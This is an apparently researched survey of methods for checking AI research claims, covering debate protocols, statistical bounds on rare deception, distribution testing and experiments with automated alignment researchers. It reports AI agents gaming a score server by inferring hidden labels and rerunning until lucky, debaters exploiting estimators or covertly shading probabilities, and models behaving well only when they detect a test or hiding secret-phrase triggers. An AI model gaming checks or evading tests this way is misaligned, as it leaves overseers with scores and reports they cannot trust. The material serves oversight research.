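
The 2023 protocol requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that an argument written this way can be far too long to produce, even when an AI system could check a much shorter version. For a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works. The debaters could avoid this by going back to splitting the argument as they go and writing out only the part in dispute, but then Bob has to know which part is wrong.

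Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can present a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, although neither can find the flaw. Suppose that x is the product of two huge primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor of x. A fast test tells both debaters that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no one knows a fast way to find them. Bob, her opponent, can only guess which range to dispute, with a one in ten chance of being right. If he is right, Alice divides that range into ten more, and he has to guess again.

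In this case Bob could show the judge the result of the fast test instead of disputing Alice's ranges. He may have no such alternative when an obfuscated argument is about a research question. The judge would then see Bob fail to find a flaw, which would also happen if Alice were right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from locating the flaw to giving a probability for each of Alice's subclaims. Alice then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and at the end the judge compares Bob's last probability with human judgement. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob was, provided she named the right direction.

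In the example, Bob says that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and gives each a 10% chance. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably choose a range without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. When she divides that range into ten, he gives each part 1%. She never finds a large error, and Bob's estimates have implied from the start that x is not prime.

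The theorem behind this protocol makes two main assumptions about correct arguments. An honest Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up. Her argument must also be stable, so that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

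A set of drug trials in which two thirds favour the drug is stable with ρ = 4, since overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable trials. If a conclusion depends on all of 1,000 steps being right, ρ is 1,000. A dishonest Bob could then defeat a true claim by casting a little doubt on every step, without being far wrong about any of them.

If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, including the correct ones. This sacrifices completeness to keep the check sound, as a checker does when she rejects any program that comes without a reason to believe it halts. The soundness holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. Ten subclaims contribute a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

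The paper is also a small example of how hard theoretical alignment research can be to check. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's present authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new definition.

### Results from 2026

In October 2026, some of the same researchers published a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob looks only at how the conclusion depends on the subclaims and doesn't have to estimate anything about the subclaims themselves. If the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, he says so and Alice loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

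Suppose Alice claims that a modelling assumption is justified because 66 of 99 relevant papers are correct and support it. If most of the papers do not support it, at least 17 of those 66 subclaims are false, and Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random. The protocol does not allow fragile arguments, such as one claiming only 50 of the 99, where a single false subclaim would be enough to change the majority and Bob would have only a one in 50 chance of picking it.

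The probabilities multiply across the levels of an argument. With three levels of this kind and ρ = 4, a single debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or one in 64. About 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability, whereas a full check would require judging 99³ subclaims, almost a million. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and an honest debater's strategy works whatever the other side does.

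Li and colleagues also proved that this is about as good as debate can get if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. With d levels, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d answers. If an argument fails whenever any of its 1,000 judgement calls is wrong, someone has to check roughly 1,000 of them. Bob could do this if he can predict what a person would say, so the limit applies to the total work and not only to human time. Checking fewer judgement calls would require knowing more about how human judgement works.

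A second debater may not be necessary for arguments that can tolerate a few errors. Chen and colleagues objected that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, at least one of which tells the truth. They constructed proofs with a single producer for computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. A dishonest producer has to falsify more than that fraction to make a false result pass, so the checker can catch it by verifying a random sample of the answers. The rest of the protocol ensures that the producer asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

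In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) give a reason for caution about using these protocols in practice. They trained language models to play games based on the prover-estimator protocol. Instead of learning to debate honestly, the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. The theorem describes the best strategies, but training may never reach them.

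*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly while pursuing another aim. In the 2023 protocol, the debater, Alice, only has to give approximately correct probabilities, so she can shade each one slightly without losing. Over many rounds, the shading can convey a good deal about something the judge never asked about. The judge still reaches the correct verdict on the question, but the protocol does not control what else the judge comes to believe. The paper proposes an additional test for persistent bias, which limits this strategy but does not rule out others.

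### Which parts of an AI paper qualify

An interactive proof can check a research claim only if the claim is stated formally. A debate requires an argument that the debaters can break into small steps and a judge who evaluates those steps correctly. Most AI papers contain some parts that meet one of these conditions and others that meet neither.

A hypothetical paper presents a training method meant to make a chatbot less deceptive. Raters read 10,000 conversations with each model and labelled 900 as deceptive for the old model and 300 for the new one. The paper also includes a theorem about the method.

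The theorem and the calculations can both be stated formally. The claim that a model with particular weights produced these conversations, given the prompts and the random numbers it used, is about a fully specified computation. So is the claim that a statistical test on the labels gives the reported result. In principle, a doubly efficient proof could convince a reader of both claims without rerunning the computations. With cryptographic proofs, a company could also keep the weights secret and publish only a digital fingerprint of them. Either kind of proof would rule out invented numbers, but would not show that the paper interprets the numbers correctly.

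The labels have no formal definition, but each is a small judgement, and the comparison does not depend on any single one. At least 600 of the 20,000 labels, or 3%, would have to be wrong for the new model to be no better than the old one in these conversations. If that many were wrong, a checker who relabelled 99 randomly chosen conversations would find at least one error with 95% probability. Honest raters also make mistakes, so in practice the checker would have to estimate the error rate, which takes a larger sample.

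She also has to label the conversations correctly herself. If the new model tells lies that neither she nor the raters recognise, her labels will match theirs and she will find nothing wrong. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can still work when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

Debate is better suited to disputes about how researchers carried out a study. A critic might say that they excluded certain conversations without good reason, that the code does not do what the text describes, or that a cited paper does not support their claim. In each case the critic can point to a particular conversation, line or passage, and a competent judge can look at it.

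Both kinds of theorem are much harder to apply to the paper's broader conclusions. A reader will want to know whether the new model deceives less or is only harder to catch, and whether it behaved well because it recognised the conversations as a test. Debaters could break these questions into smaller ones, but nobody knows how often human judges answer the smaller ones correctly. The answers to the larger questions may also depend on many correlated pieces of evidence, and a debate that follows one line of argument may not be able to combine them.

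The reader will also want to know whether the 20,000 conversations resemble the ones users will have with the model. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) shows that interactive proofs can verify some claims about data the checker knows only through samples. The reader still needs samples from the right source.

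## Claims about a whole distribution of behaviour

Nobody has a formula for what users will type to a model, so a checker can only learn about it from samples. Checking claims about a whole distribution is therefore usually limited by data rather than computing power. Some of these claims are still much easier to check than to produce, but for others the difference is small or disappears.

### Three million clean conversations

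Suppose a developer claims that a model deceives its users in fewer than one conversation in a million. A checker picks n of the users' conversations at random and finds no deception in any of them. If the true rate were p, she would see such a clean run with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e to the power −pn. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. With 95% confidence, then, the rate is below

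3/n

and the developer's claim takes about three million clean conversations to support. If a single deception turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the checker needs 4.7 million conversations instead.

A model that satisfies the claim may well fail this test. If it deceives once in two million conversations, the chance of three million clean ones is only 22%. The checker needs about 30 million conversations to tell that model from one that deceives once in a million, with a 5% risk of error either way.

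Someone also has to judge each conversation correctly. At a minute each, three million conversations would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. An AI judge is much faster but can make mistakes. If it recognises only half of the deceptions, the checker needs twice as many conversations. If it wrongly flags one honest conversation in 10,000, she has 300 false alarms to look through. If it never recognises a certain kind of lie, running more conversations won't help her find it.

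Refuting the claim can take far less work than confirming it. A single lie isn't enough, since it may be the one in a million. But suppose a tester discovers that the model lies when users ask for a refund after the deadline, and that one conversation in 10,000 includes such a request. If the model lies in 20 attempts out of 20, it almost certainly deceives in more than 80 conversations per million. Testers, including AI systems that audit other models, can search for such cases instead of waiting for them to come up.

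### When users differ from testers

The 3/n bound holds only for the source the checker drew her conversations from. Suppose 1% of users write in a language that none of the testers used. The model could deceive all of those users and still pass three million tests, even though its true rate of deception would be 10,000 in a million.

If the test includes every kind of conversation but underrepresents some, the checker can compensate by running more tests. If no kind is more than ten times as common among users as in the test, the rate among users is at most ten times the test rate, so 30 million clean tests would support the claim. But she needs some reason to believe the factor of ten, which is a second claim about distributions.

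Statisticians often measure the difference between two distributions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to the same set of outcomes. If test conversations and real ones are at distance δ, the failure rate among users can exceed the rate in the test by as much as δ. The test could therefore support a claimed failure rate of one in a million among users only if the distance were well below one in a million, which is far too small to demonstrate for conversations.

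The problem is worse if the model can detect when it is being tested. It may then behave well only when it detects a test, and no number of such tests would show the checker how it behaves elsewhere.

### A good score and the best possible score

In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a lecture at MIT, Shafer (2026) described a seller who offers a model for $1,000,000 and reports that it is 80% accurate. The buyer has to check both whether the model is 80% accurate and whether 80% is any good.

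A buyer can easily check the accuracy of a seller's model. With about 9,600 random labelled examples that the seller has never seen, she can estimate it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The number of examples she needs doesn't depend on the size of the model.

It is much harder to find out whether 80% is good. The labels may be so noisy that no model could do better, or a competent seller might have reached 95%. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) formalised this question in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*. They call their framework PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard mathematical theory of learning from examples.

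In this framework, there is a class H of models that the producer could have chosen. Each model h gives the wrong label on some share L(h) of inputs, and L(H) is the lowest share that any model in the class can reach. The producer claims that its model is nearly the best:

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

The checker can draw her own random examples and question the producer. Her check must be complete and sound, with only a small chance of error either way.

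The complexity of the class, d, usually called the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. For example, d = 1 for the class of rules that diagnose an infection when a patient's temperature is above some cutoff. Any single temperature can get either label, depending on the cutoff, but no cutoff labels the lower of two temperatures "infected" and the higher one "not infected".

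If the checker already knows that some model in the class makes no errors, L(H) is zero and she only has to measure the error of the given model. This takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, regardless of d. Finding a model with error at most ε takes at least on the order of d/ε examples. Since d can be arbitrarily large, the gap between producing and checking can be too.

Usually no model is perfect, so a checker has to compare a model's error with those of the other models in its class. Goldwasser and colleagues gave the example of a model with a 15% error, which could be excellent or very poor by that comparison. Measuring this model more carefully doesn't settle which, because the answer depends on all the models the checker hasn't seen. The claim that a model is good for its class is therefore about optimality as well as about a distribution.

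### Proving that nothing does better

Sometimes a producer can prove that the whole class is bad. In the temperature example, suppose that 15% of all patients are infected but have a temperature below 37.5 °C, and another 15% are not infected but have one above 38 °C. Any cutoff below 37.5 °C wrongly diagnoses everyone in the second group. Any cutoff at or above 37.5 °C misses everyone in the first group. So every cutoff misdiagnoses at least 15% of patients. The producer only has to name the two groups, and the checker can estimate their sizes from a few thousand patients.

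Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to models with d cutoffs, one for each range of inputs. The producer names a pair of groups for every range. Measuring each pair separately would take the checker on the order of d examples, but she can test all the group sizes the producer reports at once with roughly √d examples. Their guarantee was weaker than the definition above because it allowed the model's error to be as high as twice the lowest possible error, plus ε.

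Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, obtained the full guarantee for a similar class, in which a model answers "yes" on up to d intervals of a line and "no" elsewhere. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The producer divides the line into about d/ε pieces that are equally common in the data, and sends a table with the share of "yes" and "no" labels in each piece.
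2. The checker uses her own examples to test whether the table is accurate. This takes on the order of √d examples.
3. She calculates the best model from the table, which takes computing time but no more data.

To make the table accurate enough for this, the honest producer in the published protocol needs on the order of d² examples, although d would be enough to learn a good model. If d = 10,000, and ignoring ε, logarithms and constant factors, the checker needs 100 examples, someone who learns the model alone needs 10,000, and the honest producer needs 100 million.

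Mutreja and Shafer also proved that, for every class, the checker needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples under any protocol. The number of examples required for learning grows with d, and a producer's help can reduce that d to √d but no further. This is a far smaller saving than the sum-check protocol offers.

Leaving out constant factors again, the costs for a class with d = 1,000,000 and ε = 1% are:

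| Task | Examples needed | For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Measure one model's error to within ε | 1/ε² | 10 thousand |
| Verify that a model is within ε of the best in its class | at least √d/ε² | at least 10 million |
| Find such a model without help | d/ε² | 10 billion |

The √d comes from a situation in which the checker learns nothing until an input repeats. Suppose there are d equally common inputs, and the class contains a model for every possible way of labelling them. In one case, each label is a fair coin flip, so no model can have an error below 50%. In the other, each input has a slightly more likely label, chosen at random, so the best model's error is slightly below 50%. If the checker sees only one label per input, the labels have the same distribution in both cases. She can distinguish the cases only by testing whether labels for the same input agree more often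 than chance, and she will see few repeats before she has drawn about √d examples.

For some classes of models, checking does not even reduce the number of examples needed from d to √d. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class in which checking takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. There are about d² possible inputs and the correct label is always 1, but every model in the class labels exactly half of the inputs 0. The best model is the one whose mistakes fall on the half that comes up least often. To confirm that a model is the best, the checker has to learn a lot about how common the inputs are, which takes on the order of d examples, whatever data the producer has and whatever it tells her.

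This class was built for the purpose and doesn't resemble any model that people use. All these bounds are also for the worst possible data, and neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than the worst case requires. So a buyer can't use the theorems to work out how many examples she needs for a particular language model, but they do rule out a general method that would make "nothing in this class does better" as easy to check as "this model is 80% accurate".

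Checking can take less data if the checker accepts a weaker claim. Mutreja and Shafer also considered the claim that a model does about as well as a named algorithm would on average. If the algorithm uses the data only to calculate certain kinds of statistics, the checker can follow its steps, get the statistics from the producer and test them with fewer examples than she would need to work them out herself.

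### When the producer can run experiments

A producer may have a better kind of data than the checker, as well as more of it. In a second result, Goldwasser and colleagues assumed that the producer can choose any input and see its label, as a laboratory can choose its experiments, while the checker sees only random examples. They studied a broad class of functions that includes decision trees. Under a standard assumption, learning this class from random examples takes an infeasible amount of computing.

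In the protocol, the checker tells the producer which inputs to try. She chooses them so that her own examples already give her the answers to a random few, and the producer can't tell which. A producer that invents answers is therefore likely to contradict something she knows. She ends up with a good model that she could not have found with her own data alone.

Goldwasser and colleagues hoped that scientific papers might one day come with proofs of this kind, so that readers could verify a result from a small sample without repeating the study. They also suggested that an AI project could prove that a design fits human preferences before switching it on, without formally defining those preferences. Their theorems suggest that this second idea would take a lot of work, because the checker would still need random samples of the situations in which the AI system will act, along with correct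 human judgements of its behaviour in them.

### Why a producer cannot help to show uniformity

The √d bound for learning is closely related to an older problem, in which a producer claims that all k possible outcomes of a distribution are equally likely. The checker wants to accept if this is true and reject if the distribution is far from uniform.

For example, suppose a checker wants to know whether a distribution is uniform over k = 1,000,000 outcomes or uniform over only half of them, and she doesn't know which half. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 1/2, which is very large. Yet 100 samples from either would almost certainly all be different, so she couldn't tell which distribution they came from. With 5,000 samples, she can count repeats. She should find about 12 matching pairs if the distribution covers all the outcomes and about 25 if it covers only half.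 In general, she needs on the order of √k/ε² samples to detect a distance of ε from uniform.

Even a producer who knows the distribution perfectly cannot reduce the number of samples a checker needs to test whether it is uniform. Chiesa and Gur (2017) proved this in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*. Suppose some written proof let the checker use fewer samples. An honest producer writes this proof only when the distribution is uniform, so the proof can depend only on the uniform distribution, which the checker already knows. She could therefore write it herself. If the distribution is uniform, she will accept her own proof, just as she would have accepted the producer's. If it is far from uniform, she will reject the proof, because a sound check rejects false claims whoever wrote the proof. She could then test uniformity without the producer, using fewer than √k samples, which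 is impossible.

Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that the argument also applies when the checker can converse with the producer, because she can play both parts herself. When k is a trillion, she needs about a million samples with or without help.

A producer can help with many other claims about distributions. Chiesa and Gur showed that √k samples are enough to check any property if the producer writes out a full description of the distribution. The checker tests whether her samples fit the description, then uses it to work out whether the property holds. According to *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Tankala and colleagues, 2026), estimating how many outcomes are possible, or how evenly they are spread, takes about k samples without help and about √k with an untrusted producer. For a million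 outcomes, that is roughly a thousand samples instead of a million.

Some claims need even fewer samples. If a producer claims that at most half of the k outcomes ever occur, it can list the ones that do. The checker then draws samples and rejects the claim if any sample is not on the list. By the 3/n bound, 300 samples without a miss show with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the distribution lies outside the list, even if k is a trillion. This is an absence claim about a whole distribution, but it takes few samples to check because the producer has specified exactly what should never happen.

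Better access to the distribution also helps. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025), the checker can name two outcomes and draw a sample restricted to those two. By repeating this a few times, she learns roughly how much likelier one is than the other. With a producer's help, she can then check any property that doesn't depend on the outcomes' names, such as uniformity, and the number of samples and comparisons she needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of k.

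The protocol also establishes the actual probability of some outcomes, because comparisons alone would not be enough. If every outcome that can occur is equally likely, all the comparisons between samples show equal probabilities, whether there are a thousand such outcomes or a million. A dishonest producer could therefore overstate or understate every probability by the same factor without changing any comparison.

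Developers can calculate the probability that a language model will give any particular reply to a given prompt, but they can't calculate how likely users are to send that prompt.

### Proving a difference with a hundred samples

Canonne and colleagues studied the reverse claim, where the producer wants to show that a distribution is far from uniform. The checker then needs only a constant number of samples, however large k is. Their motivating example was a company that sells a dataset and wants to convince buyers that it contains something interesting rather than uniform noise.

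The basic protocol works like a blind taste test:

1. The checker flips a coin and keeps the result secret.
2. She draws one outcome from the uniform distribution and one from the real data.
3. She sends the producer one of the two, chosen by the coin, without saying where it came from.
4. The producer guesses whether it came from the uniform distribution or from the data.
5. The checker accepts if the guess is right.

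An honest producer guesses "data" whenever the outcome is at least as common in the data as in the uniform distribution. This guess is right with probability at least (1 + ε₂)/2 if the two distributions are at least ε₂ apart, but no strategy is right with probability above (1 + ε₁)/2 if they are at most ε₁ apart.

In the earlier example, the data covered a secret half of a million outcomes. When the checker sends an outcome from the data, the honest producer always guesses correctly. When she sends one from the uniform distribution, the producer is right only if the outcome lies outside the secret half, which happens 50% of the time. Overall, the producer is right 75% of the time. If the distance between the two distributions had been only 0.1, no producer could have done better than 55%.

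One round is weak evidence, but the checker can repeat it. If she plays 100 rounds and accepts when the producer is right more than 65 times, her chance of a wrong decision is about 2% in either case. She uses at most 100 samples from the data. Without a producer, she would need on the order of k/log k samples to tell "far from uniform" from "close to uniform" for k outcomes, which is many thousands when there are a million outcomes.

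Chiesa and Gur's argument doesn't apply here because the checker can't do the producer's job herself. A distribution can be far from uniform in countless ways, and to guess well she would have to know which one she is dealing with, which the honest producer knows and she doesn't. By contrast, when the claim is that the distribution is uniform, an honest producer has nothing to tell her.

The same protocol can show that data are far from any other single distribution the checker can sample. With a small change, it can show that two features of a dataset are related. Canonne and colleagues also extended it to show that data are far from every member of a family of distributions, as long as the checker can learn that family from few samples. To verify that the data are close to the family, the checker still needs at least about √k samples if the family includes the uniform distribution.

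### Something unusual and nothing unusual

These results suggest a parallel with AI behaviour, though this is an interpretation, since Canonne and colleagues wrote about datasets. If one distribution is a model's conversations in tests and the other is its conversations with users, then "something unusual happens with users" means that the two distributions are far apart, and "nothing unusual happens" means that they are close.

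A critic who thinks the model behaves differently with users could prove it in a blind trial. A neutral party would repeatedly flip a coin to choose between the two sources of conversations, show her a conversation from the chosen source, and ask her which source it came from. If she is right 75 times out of 100, there is a difference, and others have to accept this even if she never explains how she can tell.

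A developer who claims that nothing unusual happens can't prove it with such a trial. Her staff may guess no better than chance because there is nothing to see, or because they don't know what to look for. They can also guess badly on purpose if they want the model to pass.

However, the blind trial is useless for very rare behaviour. If the model acts differently in one conversation in a million, even a perfect guesser is right only 50.00005% of the time, and she would need trillions of rounds to show that there is a difference. Producing one of the unusual conversations would be a much better way to show it. The guesser can also succeed by noticing unimportant differences, such as users making more spelling mistakes than testers. The two sources only need to match in ways that someone would care about.

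### Asking only about differences that some test can see

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, made this kind of restriction precise. They fix a class F of tests, each of which answers yes or no for any given outcome. The fooling distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference that any test in the class can find:

dist(P, Q) = max over tests f in F of | probability of "yes" under P − probability of "yes" under Q |

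If F contains every possible test, this is the total variation distance. With a smaller class it can be much easier to check.

In their medical example, researchers record yes-or-no features for patients with a disease and want to know whether the patients differ from the general population, where every combination of features is equally common. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a test for any difference would need on the order of 2⁵⁰ patients, far more people than have ever lived. But the researchers may only want to know whether some simple rule, such as "smokers over 60", picks out a group that is overrepresented among patients. For a list of a million rules, about 14,000 patients are enough to detect, with 95% confidence, whether the share of patients who fit any of the rules differs from the share in the population by more than five percentage points. For a trillion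 rules, about 25,000 are enough.

The number grows so slowly because the researchers can reuse the same patients for every rule. In general, on the order of d/ε² samples are enough, where d is the complexity of the class of tests, measured in the same way as for a class of models. The number of samples stays manageable even if the class contains every test that a program of some fixed length and running time could carry out.

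Even with enough data, the computation may not be feasible. To show that no short program can distinguish two distributions, a checker has to find the one that best distinguishes them, and there are far too many to try one by one. Bun and colleagues found efficient methods for some classes of program, such as small decision trees. For other classes, they proved only that the data would be sufficient.

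A similar calculation applies to rare behaviour. Suppose that a checker has a million detectors, each for a different kind of misbehaviour, and that none of them goes off in 17 million random conversations. She can then say with 95% confidence that every one of the million kinds occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million. She would need three million conversations to check a single kind, so checking a million kinds takes less than six times as many. This makes it feasible to check a claim that "nothing unusual happens", provided she can describe in advance what she is afraid of.

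The guarantee covers only behaviour that the tests can detect. A model could misbehave in half of its conversations without affecting the fooling distance if no test in the class detects the misbehaviour. This risk may be small when the tests are new to the producer, but it is larger when developers have trained the model against the same tests, because such training can favour misbehaviour that the tests miss.

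Fooling distance also helps when users differ from testers. Bun and colleagues considered tests of the form "does this model give the wrong answer here?" If no such test finds a difference between two sources of inputs, then every model in the class makes errors at a similar rate on both. So the checker only has to show that test conversations resemble real ones in the ways that affect the model's errors. She still needs a sample of real conversations for this, which she may not have before release. With their method, she must also be able to look up the correct answer for any input she chooses, which is realistic for arithmetic but much less so for deception.

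### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

The 3/n bound uses only whether each conversation passed or failed, which leaves out how likely a failure was. Two prompts may both get harmless replies even though the chance of a harmful reply was one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures that their tests were too small to reveal. For each prompt in a sample, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with the unwanted behaviour. They then measured how the largest of these probabilities grew as they added prompts, and extended that trend to larger numbers of prompts.

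Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will have a one in 100 chance. A developer would then expect the behaviour to appear soon after release, even though she has never seen it. The method fits the trend with extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

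Jones and colleagues found that they could predict when behaviours would emerge in up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. If this held in general, a developer could test a few thousand prompts to get some idea of what would happen in a few million conversations.

But the forecast, unlike the 3/n bound, assumes that the worst prompts among millions are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the sample. This is plausible for a model that sometimes gives in to a persuasive request, but it fails for a model trained to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Every prompt without the phrase could have a negligible probability of producing the behaviour, leaving no trend to extend. The method may therefore work well for accidental failures, but it is not sound when a producer deliberately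 hides a failure. Like plain sampling, it is also unreliable if the prompts come from the wrong source.

### Proofs from the inside of a model

A checker who has the model's weights can try to prove something about its behaviour without relying on samples. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour.

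One study trained small networks to pick the largest number from a short list. Running such a network on every possible list would prove exactly how accurate it is. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million, which a computer can manage. But each extra number multiplies the number of lists by 64, so the method is infeasible for anything like a conversation.

A compact proof replaces most of this work with an explanation of how the network does its task. For example, the network may attend more to larger numbers and then copy the number it attends to most. The proof uses the weights to calculate how far they could depart from this explanation in the worst case. This gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and the calculation can be much shorter than checking every list.

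Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs tended to guarantee less, and the researchers needed to understand the network better to keep a short proof useful. The main obstacle was noise in the weights, the many small irregularities that no explanation covers. In practice these may largely cancel out, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same direction. These allowances add up through the calculation, so the guaranteed accuracy ends up far below the real accuracy.

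The researchers in this experiment defined the distribution of inputs themselves, so they knew it exactly, and the correct answer was always clear because it was the largest number in a list. A compact proof that a chatbot rarely deceives its users would need an equally exact description of what users type and a formal definition of deception, and nobody has either.

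## Experiments with automated AI researchers

Checking research is much easier if someone has already fixed the inputs, the correct answers and a way to score results. Researchers at Anthropic call a research problem with this kind of measurable result outcome-gradable. In April 2026, their paper *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that a team of AI agents did far better on one such problem than two of the researchers had done by hand. One co-author, Jan Leike, had argued in 2022 that AI systems could do most alignment research while people evaluated it.

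### A score that agents could optimise

The problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. It is a proxy for the future problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people. The weak model labelled training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a strong model about eight times its size learned from those labels. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

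Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy if trained on correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 70% after training on the weak model's labels instead, it has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 0.5.

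Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use. The agents had no access to the correct labels. They sent predictions to a server that returned a score, so each check took almost no resources and nobody had to understand a method to grade it.

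The score of 0.97 supports the claim that some method recovers nearly the whole gap for these two models on this dataset. But the agents could submit as often as they liked, and picking whatever scores best on a test inflates the result. A held-out test is one that the producer could not see or optimise against. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that their test had in effect become a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

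The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some used patterns in the data to find the answers without the weak model. Others repeated runs until one scored well by chance, or used the returned scores to learn about the hidden labels. When the team closed one loophole, the agents found another. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

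The automatic check was therefore unsound, because a high score did not guarantee a real improvement. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, states that the team detected and disqualified the gamed entries, and calls for people to inspect both the results and the methods in any future use of such agents. That inspection is part of the work of checking, but Wen and colleagues did not report how long it took them.

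The team tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding tasks, changing only the methods' settings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. These results are better evidence than the original score, because the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks.

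The team tried one method in Anthropic's own training system, on Claude Sonnet 4, and it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within random variation. Anthropic's announcement describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, not 0.97. They suspected that they had applied it poorly, since they had tried only one simple way of getting the model's own judgement. They may be right, but the trial gives no evidence that the method works at that scale.

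Wen and colleagues also said that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. This is first-hand testimony for a generation-verification gap, but it compares the time they spent with a guess about work they did not do, and it includes no error rate. They added that the ideas were still understandable "for now" and that they expected ideas that are harder to understand if training rewarded only results.

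The experiment did not test its most important claim, that the method can supervise a system whose work people cannot judge. Calculating a PGR requires the correct labels, which the researchers had because people can already judge chatbot replies, mathematics and code. Where people cannot make those judgments, they would have no correct labels and could not use a PGR to find out whether the method had worked.

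### Ten failures instead of one dataset

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger experiment with a more robust check. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to users who are wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions that someone has hidden in the material the model is processing). Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

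For each failure, the agents could repeatedly try changes to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured a method's gain on each benchmark as a share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any one benchmark doesn't improve. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 40%, while the ordinary average would be 57%.

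The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the distance. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

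As a final test, Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and an AI judge scores the worst behaviour. Models trained with the agents' methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison, but by widely varying amounts. The best methods for deception and prompt injection had closed 82% and 79% of the gap on their benchmarks, respectively. On the audit scale, which runs from 1 for the safest behaviour to 10, the prompt injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the deception score only fell from 7.5 to 5.7.

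A method ranked in the middle of the deception leaderboard did as well in the audit as the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they could not tell whether benchmark scores stop being informative above a certain point. Still, a buyer who saw only the 82% would have expected much more honest behaviour than the audit found.

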